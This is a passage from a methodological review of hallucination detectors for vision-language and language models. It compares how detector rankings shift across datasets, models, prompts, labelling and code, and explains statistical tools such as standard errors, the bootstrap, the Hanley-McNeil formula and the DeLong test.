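The table gives their AUROCs in per cent next to three general scores from the same run.

| Score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: Image | Text | Cross-modal | LLaVA-1.5-7B: Image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 90.3 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 54.7 |
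| Response SVAR | 83.2 | 81.5 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| Dropout Decoding (entropy) | 81.3 | 70.1 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 46.9 | 34.9 |
| VAUQ | 80.0 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| Mean token entropy | 78.9 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 69.5 | 67.3 |
| MSP | 77.7 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| Perplexity | 77.0 | 80.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 60.5 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 55.0 | 57.5 |

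On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Kendall's tau for these eight scores is 0.54 between Image and Text items, but −0.04 between Image and Cross-modal items (calculated from the table). Of the 14 pairs of scores that swap places between Image and Cross-modal items, 12 include BICR or Response SVAR. BICR leads MSP by 12.6 points on Image items but trails it by 22.6 on Cross-modal items. As with captions and POPE, all the pictures are photographs from one collection.

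Changing the model seems to affect the ranking at least as much here as changing the data source. When LLaVA-1.5-7B replaces Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the source stays the same, tau between the two rankings is −0.21 for Image, 0.18 for Text and 0.32 for Cross-modal items. But with only eight scores, tau between unrelated rankings would have an SD of 0.29, so we can't tell from these values whether the model or the source matters more.

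### A probe that learned from CLEVR

BICR (blind-image contrastive ranking) reads the VLM's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. During training, it receives this state for the real picture and for a black picture of the same size. Where the model's answer was right, training rewards BICR for being more confident with the real picture than with the black one. This should lower its confidence in answers that the model could have guessed without the picture. In use, BICR uses only the real picture, and its uncertainty is one minus its confidence.

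Wang and colleagues trained BICR on 430 CLEVR questions, each labelled by whether the VLM had answered it correctly, and applied it to VizWiz without changes. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BICR has the highest AUROC of any score on Image and Text items, at about 90% and 89%. What it learned from pictures of plain cubes and spheres therefore carried over to blurred snapshots of household objects. The comparison with black pictures contributed little, since a version without it still reaches 86% and 87%.

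On Cross-modal items, the same probe scores 54%. One possible reason is that its CLEVR training questions all had clear answers, so it was never trained on ambiguous ones. But on Gemma 4 12B, BICR reaches 87%, 87% and 80%, so training on CLEVR doesn't always have this effect.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, BICR stays near chance on all three sources. The probe may have had little to learn from, since this model seems to guess at much of CLEVR, but nobody has tested this explanation.

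BICR learned to predict wrong answers on CLEVR, but VizWiz tested whether it could spot doubtful inputs, so its 90% does not show that it can find false statements about photographs. The result is still a useful warning, because someone who had checked the probe only on poor pictures and badly worded questions would have thought it excellent and missed that it fails on ambiguous ones.

### Answer length

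On Gemma 4 12B, the number of words in the answer separates Image items from Clean ones with an AUROC of 87%, compared with 77% for semantic entropy. Length also has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on the Image items of Gemini 3.1 Pro (78% against 67%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (84% against 72%).

This is mostly because these models refuse to answer when the picture is bad. Gemma 4 12B refuses 71% of the Image questions and 3% of the Clean ones, and explaining that a label is too blurry to read takes more words than naming the product. For InternVL3.5-8B, which refuses only 8% of the Image questions, length is no better than chance (50%), while semantic entropy reaches 82%.

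To measure what the scores add beyond answer length, Wang and colleagues controlled for length in two ways and kept the lower result. One method compared only answers of equal length, and the other removed the trend between score and length measured on Clean items. On Image items, the best sampling-based score then reaches 67% on Gemma 4 12B and 51% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini figure depends heavily on the length control, and rises to 66% if one uses the length of the full answer rather than just its first 20 tokens. On Text items, the best score stays above 70% on all nine VLMs, so length can't explain those results.

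Answer length, like a word's position in a caption, works as a detector only while the format of the text stays the same. When Wang and colleagues added "Answer with a short phrase." to the same questions about the same photographs, refusals of Image questions fell on all four models they tried. On Gemma 4 12B, length had scored higher than the best uncertainty score, but with the added instruction length reached 82% and the best uncertainty score 88%.

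Refusals cause a further problem for hallucination detection because a refusal to read a blurred label is not a false statement. A score that is high for refusals can therefore separate Image from Clean items very well without detecting a single hallucination.

P(True) may suffer from the opposite effect. On Gemma 4 12B, its AUROC on Image items is 29%, so the model is more confident in its answers about bad pictures than about good ones. That would make sense if the answers are usually refusals, because a model that has said the picture is too blurry should say yes when asked whether this is true. When the prompt asks for a short phrase, the AUROC rises to 79%.

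P(True) does much better when the task is to find wrong answers. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested it and other scores on twelve open VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using five visual question-answering benchmarks grouped by expected answer length. The table shows AUROC in per cent for three of the scores. Kernel language entropy is related to semantic entropy but allows for degrees of similarity between answers.

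| Score | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 75 | 64 | 57 |
| P(True) | 69 | 72 | 72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 76 | 68 | 74 |

Token entropy scores six points higher than P(True) on short answers and 15 points lower on long ones. Seifi and colleagues explain that whether a long answer is right depends far less on the entropy of any single token. Entropy also rose in the ranking on POPE and CLEVR when short answers replaced captions. However, the three length groups contain different benchmarks, so they differ in more than answer length.

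The result for short answers also depends on the temperature used to measure the entropy. Seifi and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model pick the most probable token almost every time, and ran the model again at a temperature of 1 to measure the entropy. When they measured it at 0.1 too, its AUROC fell from 75% to 62%, which is below P(True). On long answers, the ranking depends on the size of the model. Kernel language entropy scores highest on average, but P(True) scores higher with the largest VLMs (26 to 72 billion parameters), at 76% compared with 72%.

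### New errors on CLEVR

When Wang and colleagues scattered black and white pixels over CLEVR scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from a right to a wrong answer on 40.9% of the attribute questions. Changes in the uncertainty scores only weakly indicated such errors, with a median AUROC of 60% across all models, scores, question types and kinds of damage.

The score after the damage does better on its own, with a median of 69%. This is plausible because some questions are hard for a model from the start, and that difficulty helps predict which answers will turn wrong. Subtracting the original score removes this information.

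Some of the answers counted as hallucinations correctly describe the damaged image. One kind of damage, solarization, inverts the brightness of almost every pixel, which turns a red cube roughly cyan. If a model calls the cube cyan, its answer counts as a new error because the scene graph still lists the cube as red. Wang and colleagues warn about this. Solarization causes more errors on attribute questions than any other damage on six of the seven VLMs they tested this way, and almost as many as blur on the seventh.

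About 80% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's new errors come from answers cut off by the limit on output length. Without these answers, the median AUROC of the score change falls from 66% to 50%. The scores may have detected incomplete answers rather than misread pictures.

Rendered scenes allow a test of ambiguous questions that is hard to do with photographs. In a scene with a yellow metal cube and a metal sphere of another colour, removing "yellow" from "What shape is the yellow metal object?" leaves two possible answers. Wang and colleagues compared such edits with edits that left only one possible answer. The ambiguous edits raised the sampling-based scores more often, by 28 percentage points on both Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so these scores do respond when a question clearly has several answers. They responded much less to edits intended to create a mismatch between a photograph and its question,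 but nobody checked whether those edits had worked.

### Mistakes in the synthetic labels

Scene graphs do not guarantee correct labels. Wang and colleagues wrote their own CLEVR questions, 150 for each of four types, and calculated the answers from the scene graphs. When they later checked all 600, they flagged 138. For 21 existence questions, the stored answer contradicted the scene. Another 93 questions, 70 of them about relations, described an object in a way that fitted several. The other 24 were relation questions with more than one right answer.

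They removed the flagged questions, which left only 56 of the 150 relation questions. Without the check, most of the results on spatial relations would have come from faulty questions. The original CLEVR questions should have fewer such problems because Johnson and colleagues' software rejects ambiguous references, but new questions written for CLEVR scenes lack that protection.

The marking method can distort results even more. A common shortcut is to count an answer as right if it contains the expected string. This rejects "three" when the label is "3", and accepts an answer containing "not" when the label is "no". With this method, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on counting questions would have been 12.7%, compared with 98.7% using a program that converts number words and matches whole words.

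So the model got 148 of the 150 counting questions right, but string matching would have accepted only 19 of its answers and rejected at least 129 correct ones. With labels from string matching, a perfect hallucination detector would look useless, while a detector that gave higher scores to number words than to digits might look excellent. The better program's labels are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues did not compare them with human ones.

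### The same pattern in text

If the look of the images were the main reason why rankings change, one would expect more stable rankings where there are no images at all. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on text, using three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) and four datasets:

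- RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that should stick to a given text. People marked the passages that the text does not support.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions without giving a source.
- LongWiki asks for long factual answers.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist, and the model should say so.

The average tau between rankings was only 0.09 to 0.13 when the model stayed the same and the dataset changed. When the dataset stayed the same and the model changed, it was 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. For unrelated rankings of this many scores, tau would average 0 with an SD of about 0.10, so the ranking on one dataset is a poor predictor of the ranking on another.

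The next table shows some of the changes behind these numbers. The values are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the three models. AttentionScore uses the attention weights between text tokens. Semantic density compares the meanings of sampled answers.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | 69 | 59 | 47 | 72 |
| Semantic density | 45 | 75 | 59 | 42 |
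| MSP | 64 | 71 | 56 | 67 |
| Number of tokens | 69 | 61 | 49 | 70 |

AttentionScore beats semantic density by 24 points on RAGTruth and 30 on NonExistentRefusal, but trails it by 16 on PreciseWikiQA and 12 on LongWiki. These reversals are as large as most of those between MSCOCO and CLEVR.

AttentionScore also closely tracks the number of tokens, and on RAGTruth length helps predict hallucination. In responses from the larger Llama 2 model, the share with a hallucination rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. For this model, counting tokens gives an AUROC of 75%, the best result of all. Among responses of similar length, the count performs close to chance. But length can't explain everything, since MSP still works on Mistral 7B when Agnimo and colleagues compare responses of similar length.

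Two of their checks help to rule out the choice of judge and the kind of error as causes. They replaced the language model that had judged the answers on three of the datasets, and the comparison between the scores stayed stable. On RAGTruth, they ranked the scores separately for statements that contradict the given text and for statements that have no basis in it, and the two rankings were very similar. The datasets still differ in several ways at once, such as the task, the length of the answers and what counts as an error, which makes the cause hard to isolate, as with MSCOCO and CLEVR.

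The finding that the dataset matters more than the model also depends partly on which datasets and models were tested. Agnimo and colleagues picked four tasks because they were different, but the three models are similar in age and size, and two belong to the same family. A more varied set of models might have shown lower agreement.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, used newer and more varied models: three GPT models (4.1-mini, 5.1 and 5.4) and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Six of their seven benchmarks are text, and in the seventh, models read the amounts on handwritten cheques. They compared 13 methods, grouped into five families, in 26 combinations of model and benchmark.

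No family of detectors leads in every combination. Stacked, a classifier that combines token probabilities with the disagreement between sampled answers, leads or ties in 11. CoCoA, which multiplies an answer's uncertainty by how much its meaning differs from that of the other sampled answers, leads or ties in seven. TopK, which uses token probabilities from several answers, leads in five. One other family leads in three and another in one.

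Counting wins makes the ranking look less stable than it is, because a method can lose by very little. Pawar and colleagues also measured how far each family fell short of the best one. The best version of Stacked was within five AUROC points of the best family in 20 of the 26 combinations, and within two points in 16. However, Stacked has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples of the same benchmark, so its results don't show that a detector trained on one dataset would work on another.

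The study shows that whether semantic entropy works can depend on the data. The score is zero when all the samples agree in meaning. This happened for 39% of the hallucinated answers on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. It happened for 99% on summaries of financial texts full of similar names and figures, where the models made the same mistake every time, so the score gave almost no signal for detecting these errors.

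The model can matter just as much. On the cheques, a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity rises from 58% with GPT-4.1-mini to 77% with GPT-5.4. But each benchmark has only 30 to 200 items, and on every benchmark the leading method's confidence interval overlaps that of at least one rival. Some of the changes in which method ranks first may therefore be noise, and how far each family falls short is a better guide than how often it wins.

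## What varies between runs and how to measure it

Detectors whose scores differ by only a point or two can swap ranks by chance, so a change in ranking is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary. Papers usually report this variation as a ± figure after the score. For example, Lai and colleagues report an AUROC of 73.32 ± 1.85 for GLSim on Qwen3-VL and MSCOCO. The ± figure includes only variation from what the researchers changed between runs.

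"Three seeds" can therefore mean different things. For Lai and colleagues, the seeds presumably changed only the images. Chen and colleagues took their main results from a single greedy run, then repeated it as a check at temperature 1 with three seeds, which changed the captions, apparently for the same 5,000 images. Their confidence intervals were small but don't include variation from the choice of images. Lai and colleagues' standard deviations don't include variation from the sampling of captions.

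### Six sources of variation

| Source | A rerun that shows it | A rerun that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | a new random draw of images or questions | the same items with a new seed |
| Sampled answers | new answers to the same questions | greedy decoding |
| Training of the detector | retraining with a new seed | the saved detector on new items |
| Prompt | the same images with a reworded instruction | any number of runs with one prompt |
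| Labels | a second labelling method on the same answers | any rerun of the same labelling script |
| Implementation | separately written code | any rerun of the same code |

Variation between sampled answers matters most for scores such as semantic entropy, which compare several answers to one question. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing language models, warns that one model's score can differ between two sampled evaluations by more than the published gap between two models.

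Wang and colleagues measured how much uncertainty scores vary between runs. They drew a second set of ten answers to the same VizWiz questions from four VLMs and correlated the items' scores across the two draws. Within a single source of uncertainty, the lowest rank correlation was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.52 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. AUROC varies less than the individual scores because it combines many items, but it can still vary enough to change which score ranks first. On Gemini 3.8 Flash's Cross-modal items, one score led by 4.1 points in the first draw but was no longer the best in the second.

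The training seed matters only for detectors that learn from examples, such as BICR and TruthLens. It typically sets the starting weights and the order of the training items. Results for detectors without training can also vary if someone tunes their settings, because the settings may depend on the images used. Chen and colleagues tuned four detectors on 500 images, and another 500 might have led to other settings. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the sample of data, the starting weights and the choice of settings all markedly affected results.

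Rewording the prompt can change scores even when the meaning stays the same. Lai and colleagues tried longer and shorter versions of their instruction to describe the image. On LLaVA-1.5, InsLen scored 89.33% with the long versions and 85.63% with the short ones. On Qwen3-VL, the difference was only 0.6 points.

Asking for small objects first changed the ranking of detectors in Chen and colleagues' tests. On Qwen3-VL, even the milder request to start with the most obvious objects changed the ranking. Contextual Lens rose from 67.4% to 71.0%, and Internal Confidence fell from 69.1% to 66.0%. Among the six older detectors that Lai and colleagues also tested, Contextual Lens moved from fourth place to second and Internal Confidence from second to fifth. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, all 18 scores are identical to the decimal under both prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that this model is not very sensitive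 to the change, but identical scores would require it to write practically the same 5,000 captions, so a copying error is also possible.

Small labelling decisions also affect the results. Wang and colleagues marked only the first 20 tokens of each answer. When they marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's full answers to the damaged CLEVR questions instead, 188 of 4,620 labels changed, and the number of new errors fell from 857 to 779. Rerunning either marking method would reproduce its labels exactly, so the spread between reruns would not include this difference.

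The code that generates the answers had the largest effect in Wang and colleagues' checks. They first sampled Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers with an older program, then sampled them again with the program they used for the other models. Both programs sampled from the 50 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the AUROCs on Cross-modal items in per cent.

| Score | Older program | Newer program |
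|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 80 | 78 |
| Lexical similarity | 76 | 69 |
| DegMat | 60 | 76 |
| LUQ | 54 | 70 |

Lexical similarity falls from second place to last. Changing the program changed the LUQ score by about 16 points, while two separate draws with the newer program differed by half a point (70.0% and 70.5%).

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose $k$ runs give the AUROCs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, with the mean $\bar x$. Their standard deviation (SD) is

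$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}{k-1}}$$

and describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The standard error (SE) of the mean is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

and describes the uncertainty of the mean itself. More runs make the SE smaller, but they don't make the SD smaller. They only make it a better estimate. A paper that writes "± 1.85" without saying which of the two it means leaves the reader unsure by a factor of 1.7 for three runs.

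A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$\bar x \pm t_{k-1} \cdot \text{SE}$$

If researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true mean. The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for $s$ being an estimate. It is 4.30 for three runs and close to 2 for many runs.

For GLSim on Qwen3-VL, the SE is 1.85/√3 = 1.07 points, and the interval is 73.32 ± 4.60, or 68.7% to 77.9%. A reader who takes "± 1.85" as a margin of error would expect a much narrower interval.

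An SD estimated from three runs is also very uncertain. With 95% confidence, the true SD lies between 0.52 and 6.28 times the observed one, or between 1.0 and 11.6 points for GLSim. The next table shows how much a few more runs narrow this range.

| Runs | Multiplier | Half-width of the interval for the mean, in SDs | True SD, as a multiple of the observed SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.28 |
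| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.46 |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval for the mean. These figures assume that the runs are independent, that their scores are roughly normally distributed, and that $s$ has $k-1$ in the denominator. Some software divides by $k$ by default, which makes the SD of three runs 18% too small.

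### When runs share their images

Runs that draw on the same pool of images are not independent. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 images and each run uses a random 5,000. Any two runs share about half of their images, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If each run uses all 10,000 images with greedy decoding, the standard deviation across runs is zero, even though another 10,000 photographs of the same kind would have given a different score.

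Let $\sigma$ be the SD that runs with entirely separate images would have, and $f$ the share of images that two runs have in common. To a good approximation,

$$\text{expected SD between runs} = \sigma\sqrt{1-f}, \qquad \text{true SE of the mean} = \sigma\sqrt{f + \frac{1-f}{k}}$$

With $f$ = 1/2 and three runs, the SD is about 0.71σ. Dividing it by √3 gives an SE of 0.41σ, but the true SE is 0.82σ, twice as large. Adding runs hardly helps, because the true SE never falls below 0.71σ.

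Sharing images between runs causes less error when the image pool is large. Chen and colleagues took their images from MSCOCO's 2014 validation set, which has 40,504 photographs. If Lai and colleagues did too, two of their runs shared about 12% of their images, which would make the standard deviation 6% too small and the usual standard error of the mean 16% too small.

The same arithmetic applies to anything else that all the runs share, such as the prompt or the labels, with $f$ as the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared choices. If that fraction is one half, the mean of a hundred runs that share those choices still has an SE of 0.71σ, whereas the mean of three runs that vary everything has an SE of 0.58σ. This helps to explain a result that Bouthillier and colleagues call counter-intuitive. An ideal comparison would optimise the whole training procedure afresh in every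 trial. They found that a method using 51 times less computing came closer to this ideal when it varied more things at once.

### The bootstrap

Three totals contain little information about chance, but a single run contains thousands of scored items. The bootstrap uses these to estimate how much the AUROC would change with other images. It needs no new answers from the model:

1. List the $n$ images of the run, each with all its scored words or questions.
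2. Draw $n$ images from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images then appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Compute the AUROC from the words of the drawn images, counting an image's words twice if the image came up twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 2,000 times.
5. Take the SD of the 2,000 AUROCs as the SE of the original one. For a 95% interval, sort them and cut off the lowest 50 and the highest 50.

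Step 2 resamples images rather than words because words from the same caption are not independent. If a photograph is dark, the model may hallucinate several objects in it, and the detector may give them all similar scores. Resampling individual words would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Questions about the same picture are not independent either. POPE has six questions about each of 500 photographs, so its 3,000 questions provide less information than 3,000 questions about different photographs would.

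As a rule of thumb, if every image has $m$ items and $\rho$ is the correlation between items of the same image, the variance is about $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the items were independent. With six items per image and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 2.5 times as large and the SE is 1.6 times as large.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives clustered standard errors, which account for such groups of related items. According to *evalci*, which cites this work, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual standard errors when an evaluation samples the same item repeatedly. At a factor of three, nine answers contain only as much information as one independent answer.

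Wang and colleagues followed this procedure with 2,000 draws and kept all the rows of an image together. That matters most in their experiments with damaged pictures, where the same image appears in many versions. On the VizWiz sets of about 150 items each, the 95% intervals extend 4 to 7 points on either side of the AUROC. For example, semantic entropy scores 85% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Image items, with an interval from 81% to 90%. Wang and colleagues conclude that sets of this size are too small to rank methods with similar scores.

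The bootstrap also accounts for some of the randomness in sampled answers. Each item's score depends on the answers drawn for it, so redrawing the items captures that variation too, provided that the model sampled the answers independently. The interval excludes anything that affects all the items together. For example, changing the sampling program moved LUQ by about 16 points, far outside an interval of 4 to 7 points. Including the training seed of a detector such as BICR requires retraining it several times and redrawing the items within each version.

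### The rarer class sets the precision

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 that estimates the SE of an AUROC from three numbers. These are the AUROC itself ($A$, as a fraction), the number of hallucinated items ($n_h$) and the number of correct ones ($n_c$):

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_h-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_h\, n_c}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

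$Q_1$ estimates how often the detector ranks two random hallucinated items both above the same correct item, and $Q_2$ how often it ranks one hallucinated item above two random correct ones. The formula treats all items as independent, so its SE is too small when several items come from one image.

The standard error (SE) formula agrees well with Wang and colleagues' bootstrap, whose test sets contain separate images. With 150 items in each class and an AUROC of 85%, 1.96 SEs come to 4.4 points, and the bootstrap interval extends about 4.5 points on either side. For semantic entropy on Qwen3.8-27B's Cross-modal items, with 122 items in one class, 150 in the other and an AUROC of 67%, both methods give about 6.5 points.

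At an AUROC of 50%, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_h + n_c + 1}{12\, n_h\, n_c}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{12\, n_h}} \quad \text{if hallucinations are rare}$$

The approximation does not depend on the number of correct items. With 2,500 items in each class, the SE is 0.8 points. With 30 hallucinated and 4,970 correct items, it is 5.3 points, and doubling the number of correct items lowers it by only about 0.01 points. Reducing the SE to one point would take about 830 hallucinated items, or nearly 140,000 questions if the model gets 0.6% of them wrong.

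LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 seems to get only about 30 of 5,000 answers wrong on CLEVR, judging by the AUPRs of the three detectors from Lai and colleagues that perform near chance. This estimate is rough because those detectors may not rank answers exactly at random. But the standard error would still be 5.8 points with 25 wrong answers and 4.6 points with 40.

If the runs used separate questions, the SD between them should be about the same as the SE of a single run. The next table compares the two, in points of AUROC, for the seven detectors with results on every benchmark. The number of hallucinated words on MSCOCO is based on an assumed three object words per image, as in the LLaVA-1.5 captions that Jiang, Chen and colleagues studied. The number for LLaVA-1.5 on CLEVR comes from the accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured.

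| Benchmark and model | Items in the rarer class (estimate) | SE from the formula | SDs reported by Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 3,500 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| CLEVR, LLaVA-1.5 | 2,200 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| CLEVR, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 30 | about 5 | 0.9 to 3.7 |

The expected spread grows tenfold from the first row to the last, but the reported SDs hardly change. On CLEVR with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, GLSim's SD is 0.93. If the true SD were above 5, three runs would have about a 3% chance of producing one this small. All seven detectors have SDs below 4, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although they share the same three runs, so their results aren't independent evidence.

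Several things could explain why the SDs on CLEVR are so small. The model may have made more mistakes than the AUPRs suggest. The accuracy Wu and colleagues report for this model implies 100 wrong answers, which would give an expected SD of 2.9 points and fit the reported values much better. The three runs may have shared many questions. Or the figures may be SEs of the mean, which would lower the expected value to about 3 points.

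None of these explanations accounts for the reported SDs on MSCOCO, which are larger than expected. Words from the same caption are correlated, but with three words per image, this correlation should raise the SE to about 0.9 points at most. Something besides the choice of images may have varied, or the captions may have contained fewer scored words. Publishing the score and label of every item would let anyone settle the question with a bootstrap. Until then, these SDs are a poor basis for deciding which differences on CLEVR are real.

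### The same detectors in two laboratories

Lai and colleagues in Guangzhou and Chen and colleagues in Princeton tested six of the same detectors on MSCOCO captions from the same models. Both groups used the same decoding, length limit and number of images per run. The table gives the AUROCs as percentages for two of the models.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Lai and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, Chen and colleagues |
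|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 65.19 | 72.4 | 64.12 | 66.5 |
| Entropy | 63.29 | 73.4 | 66.23 | 68.5 |
| Internal Confidence | 73.45 | 78.6 | 67.68 | 69.1 |
| SVAR | 73.97 | 81.1 | 75.36 | 79.3 |
| Contextual Lens | 70.83 | 79.3 | 63.35 | 67.4 |
| GLSim | 83.24 | 83.5 | 73.32 | 64.7 |

On Qwen3-VL, GLSim ranks second of the six detectors in Guangzhou and last in Princeton. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.33, and GLSim is in four of the five pairs that change order.

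The gap of 8.6 points almost certainly comes from a difference in set-up. It is 4.7 times the SD that Lai and colleagues report for GLSim, but that SD comes from only three runs and can't quite rule out chance by itself. If single runs vary equally in both laboratories, the 95% interval for the difference between a mean of three runs and a single run is ±9.2 points. However, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an SE below one point for this many words. The other five detectors also score 1.4 to 4.1 points higher in Princeton, while GLSim scores lower.

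Lai and colleagues report that 10.66% of Qwen3-VL's object words are hallucinated, and Chen and colleagues report 20.8%, but the two groups scored different sets of words. Chen and colleagues count only the first mention of an object, whereas Lai and colleagues describe their figure as a share of all generated object tokens. Captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones, so counting repeats lowers the share of hallucinations, especially in long captions like those of Qwen3-VL. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two shares are much closer, at 22.34% and 25.1%.

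Chen and colleagues also match words to tokens more strictly. Simpler matching can find "table" inside "tablecloth", or "man" in "a calm man" when the software joins the words without spaces, and then the detector scores the wrong token. They left out the word "orange", and the prompts differ slightly.

These differences apply to all six detectors, so GLSim's drop probably has a more specific cause. For Qwen3-VL, Lai and colleagues compute the local similarity from 16 image patches. They say they kept the older detectors' original settings, which would give the global similarity a weight of about 0.6. Chen and colleagues tuned GLSim on 500 images and chose eight patches and a weight of 0.3. Tuning should have raised the score, so poor settings probably don't explain the drop unless the search missed the good ones.

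Lai and colleagues' ablation suggests that the two groups' GLSim scores may differ because of the global similarity, which compares the object word with the last token of the prompt. In their set-up, the local similarity alone scores 65.43%, close to Chen and colleagues' 64.7% for the whole of GLSim. Adding the global similarity raises Lai and colleagues' score by almost eight points, but the low weight Chen and colleagues chose for it suggests that it contributed little to theirs. In a chat model, formatting tokens follow the user's instruction, so one group may have used the last word of the instruction and the other a formatting token, though this is only a guess.

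For LLaVA-1.5-7B, both groups used 32 patches for GLSim, and their GLSim scores agree to within 0.3 points. The other five detectors, including NLL and entropy, score 5 to 10 points higher in the Princeton group's results. NLL and entropy have no settings to tune, so their scores can differ only because of the captions, the words, the labels or the tokens chosen for scoring. The two groups still rank the detectors similarly, with a tau of 0.73.

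On InstructBLIP, the two laboratories' rankings of these six detectors have a tau of 0.07. Lai and colleagues' own rankings on MSCOCO and Objects365 agree better, with a tau of 0.47. For this model, changing the laboratory altered the order more than changing the collection of photographs did. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues tuned SVAR for InstructBLIP and because four of their detectors score within 2.4 points of one another.

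Both groups have published their code. Running both programs on one fixed set of captions and labels would show how much of the disagreement comes from the detectors. Swapping the captions, the word matching and the labels one at a time would then show where the rest comes from.

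## Deciding whether one detector is better and whether the order has changed

A comparison of two detectors should use the difference between their AUROCs on the same items, because the uncertainty of each AUROC alone does not show how uncertain the difference is. The two detectors usually score the same words or answers. If a run happens to contain many easy hallucinations, both AUROCs rise, and the difference between them changes less than either one.

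### Why shared items help

For two detectors with AUROCs $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to be too high or too low together. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, call this the typical case when both sets of predictions concern the same individuals. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error (SE) of 1 point and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The SE of the difference is then √(1 + 1 − 1.4) = 0.77 points, compared with 1.41 if the covariance is ignored. A two-point gap is therefore 2.6 SEs with the covariance included and 1.4 SEs without it.

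Pairing also reduces the number of test items needed. Suppose two detectors score about 70%, hallucinations are rare, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives about 1,500 hallucinated items without pairing and about 450 with it, if the correlation is again 0.7. When the correlation is unknown, Grolleau and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot set that has labels and both detectors' scores. The researcher then draws many larger sets from it with replacement, tests for a difference between the detectors in each, and counts how often the test detects a difference.

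The gain depends on which two detectors are compared. InsLen contains GLSim's local similarity, so their errors are probably correlated. Entropy and Internal Confidence use different information and may have little covariance.

### The DeLong test

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, gave a way to estimate both variances and the covariance from a single set of items. For the difference between two detectors, it comes down to four steps:

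1. For each hallucinated item, find the share of correct items that detector A ranks as less suspicious. Do the same for B and subtract.
2. For each correct item, find the share of hallucinated items that A ranks as more suspicious. Do the same for B and subtract.
3. Divide the variance of the first set of differences by the number of hallucinated items, and the variance of the second set by the number of correct items. The sum is the variance of $A-B$.
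4. Divide the gap by the square root of that sum. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the caption with the dog and the sofa, both hypothetical detectors had an AUROC of 66.7%. Detector A ranks the clock above all four correct objects and B ranks it above three, a difference of +25 points. The difference is −25 for the cat and 0 for the table. Among the correct objects, it is +33 for the lamp, −33 for the rug, and 0 for the sofa and the dog. The variances of these two sets of differences are 625 and 741, so the SE of the difference in AUROC is √(625/3 + 741/4) = 19.8 points. Ignoring the covariance would give an SE of 35.7 points. Seven items are far too few for the test to be valid, but the calculation is the same for thousands.

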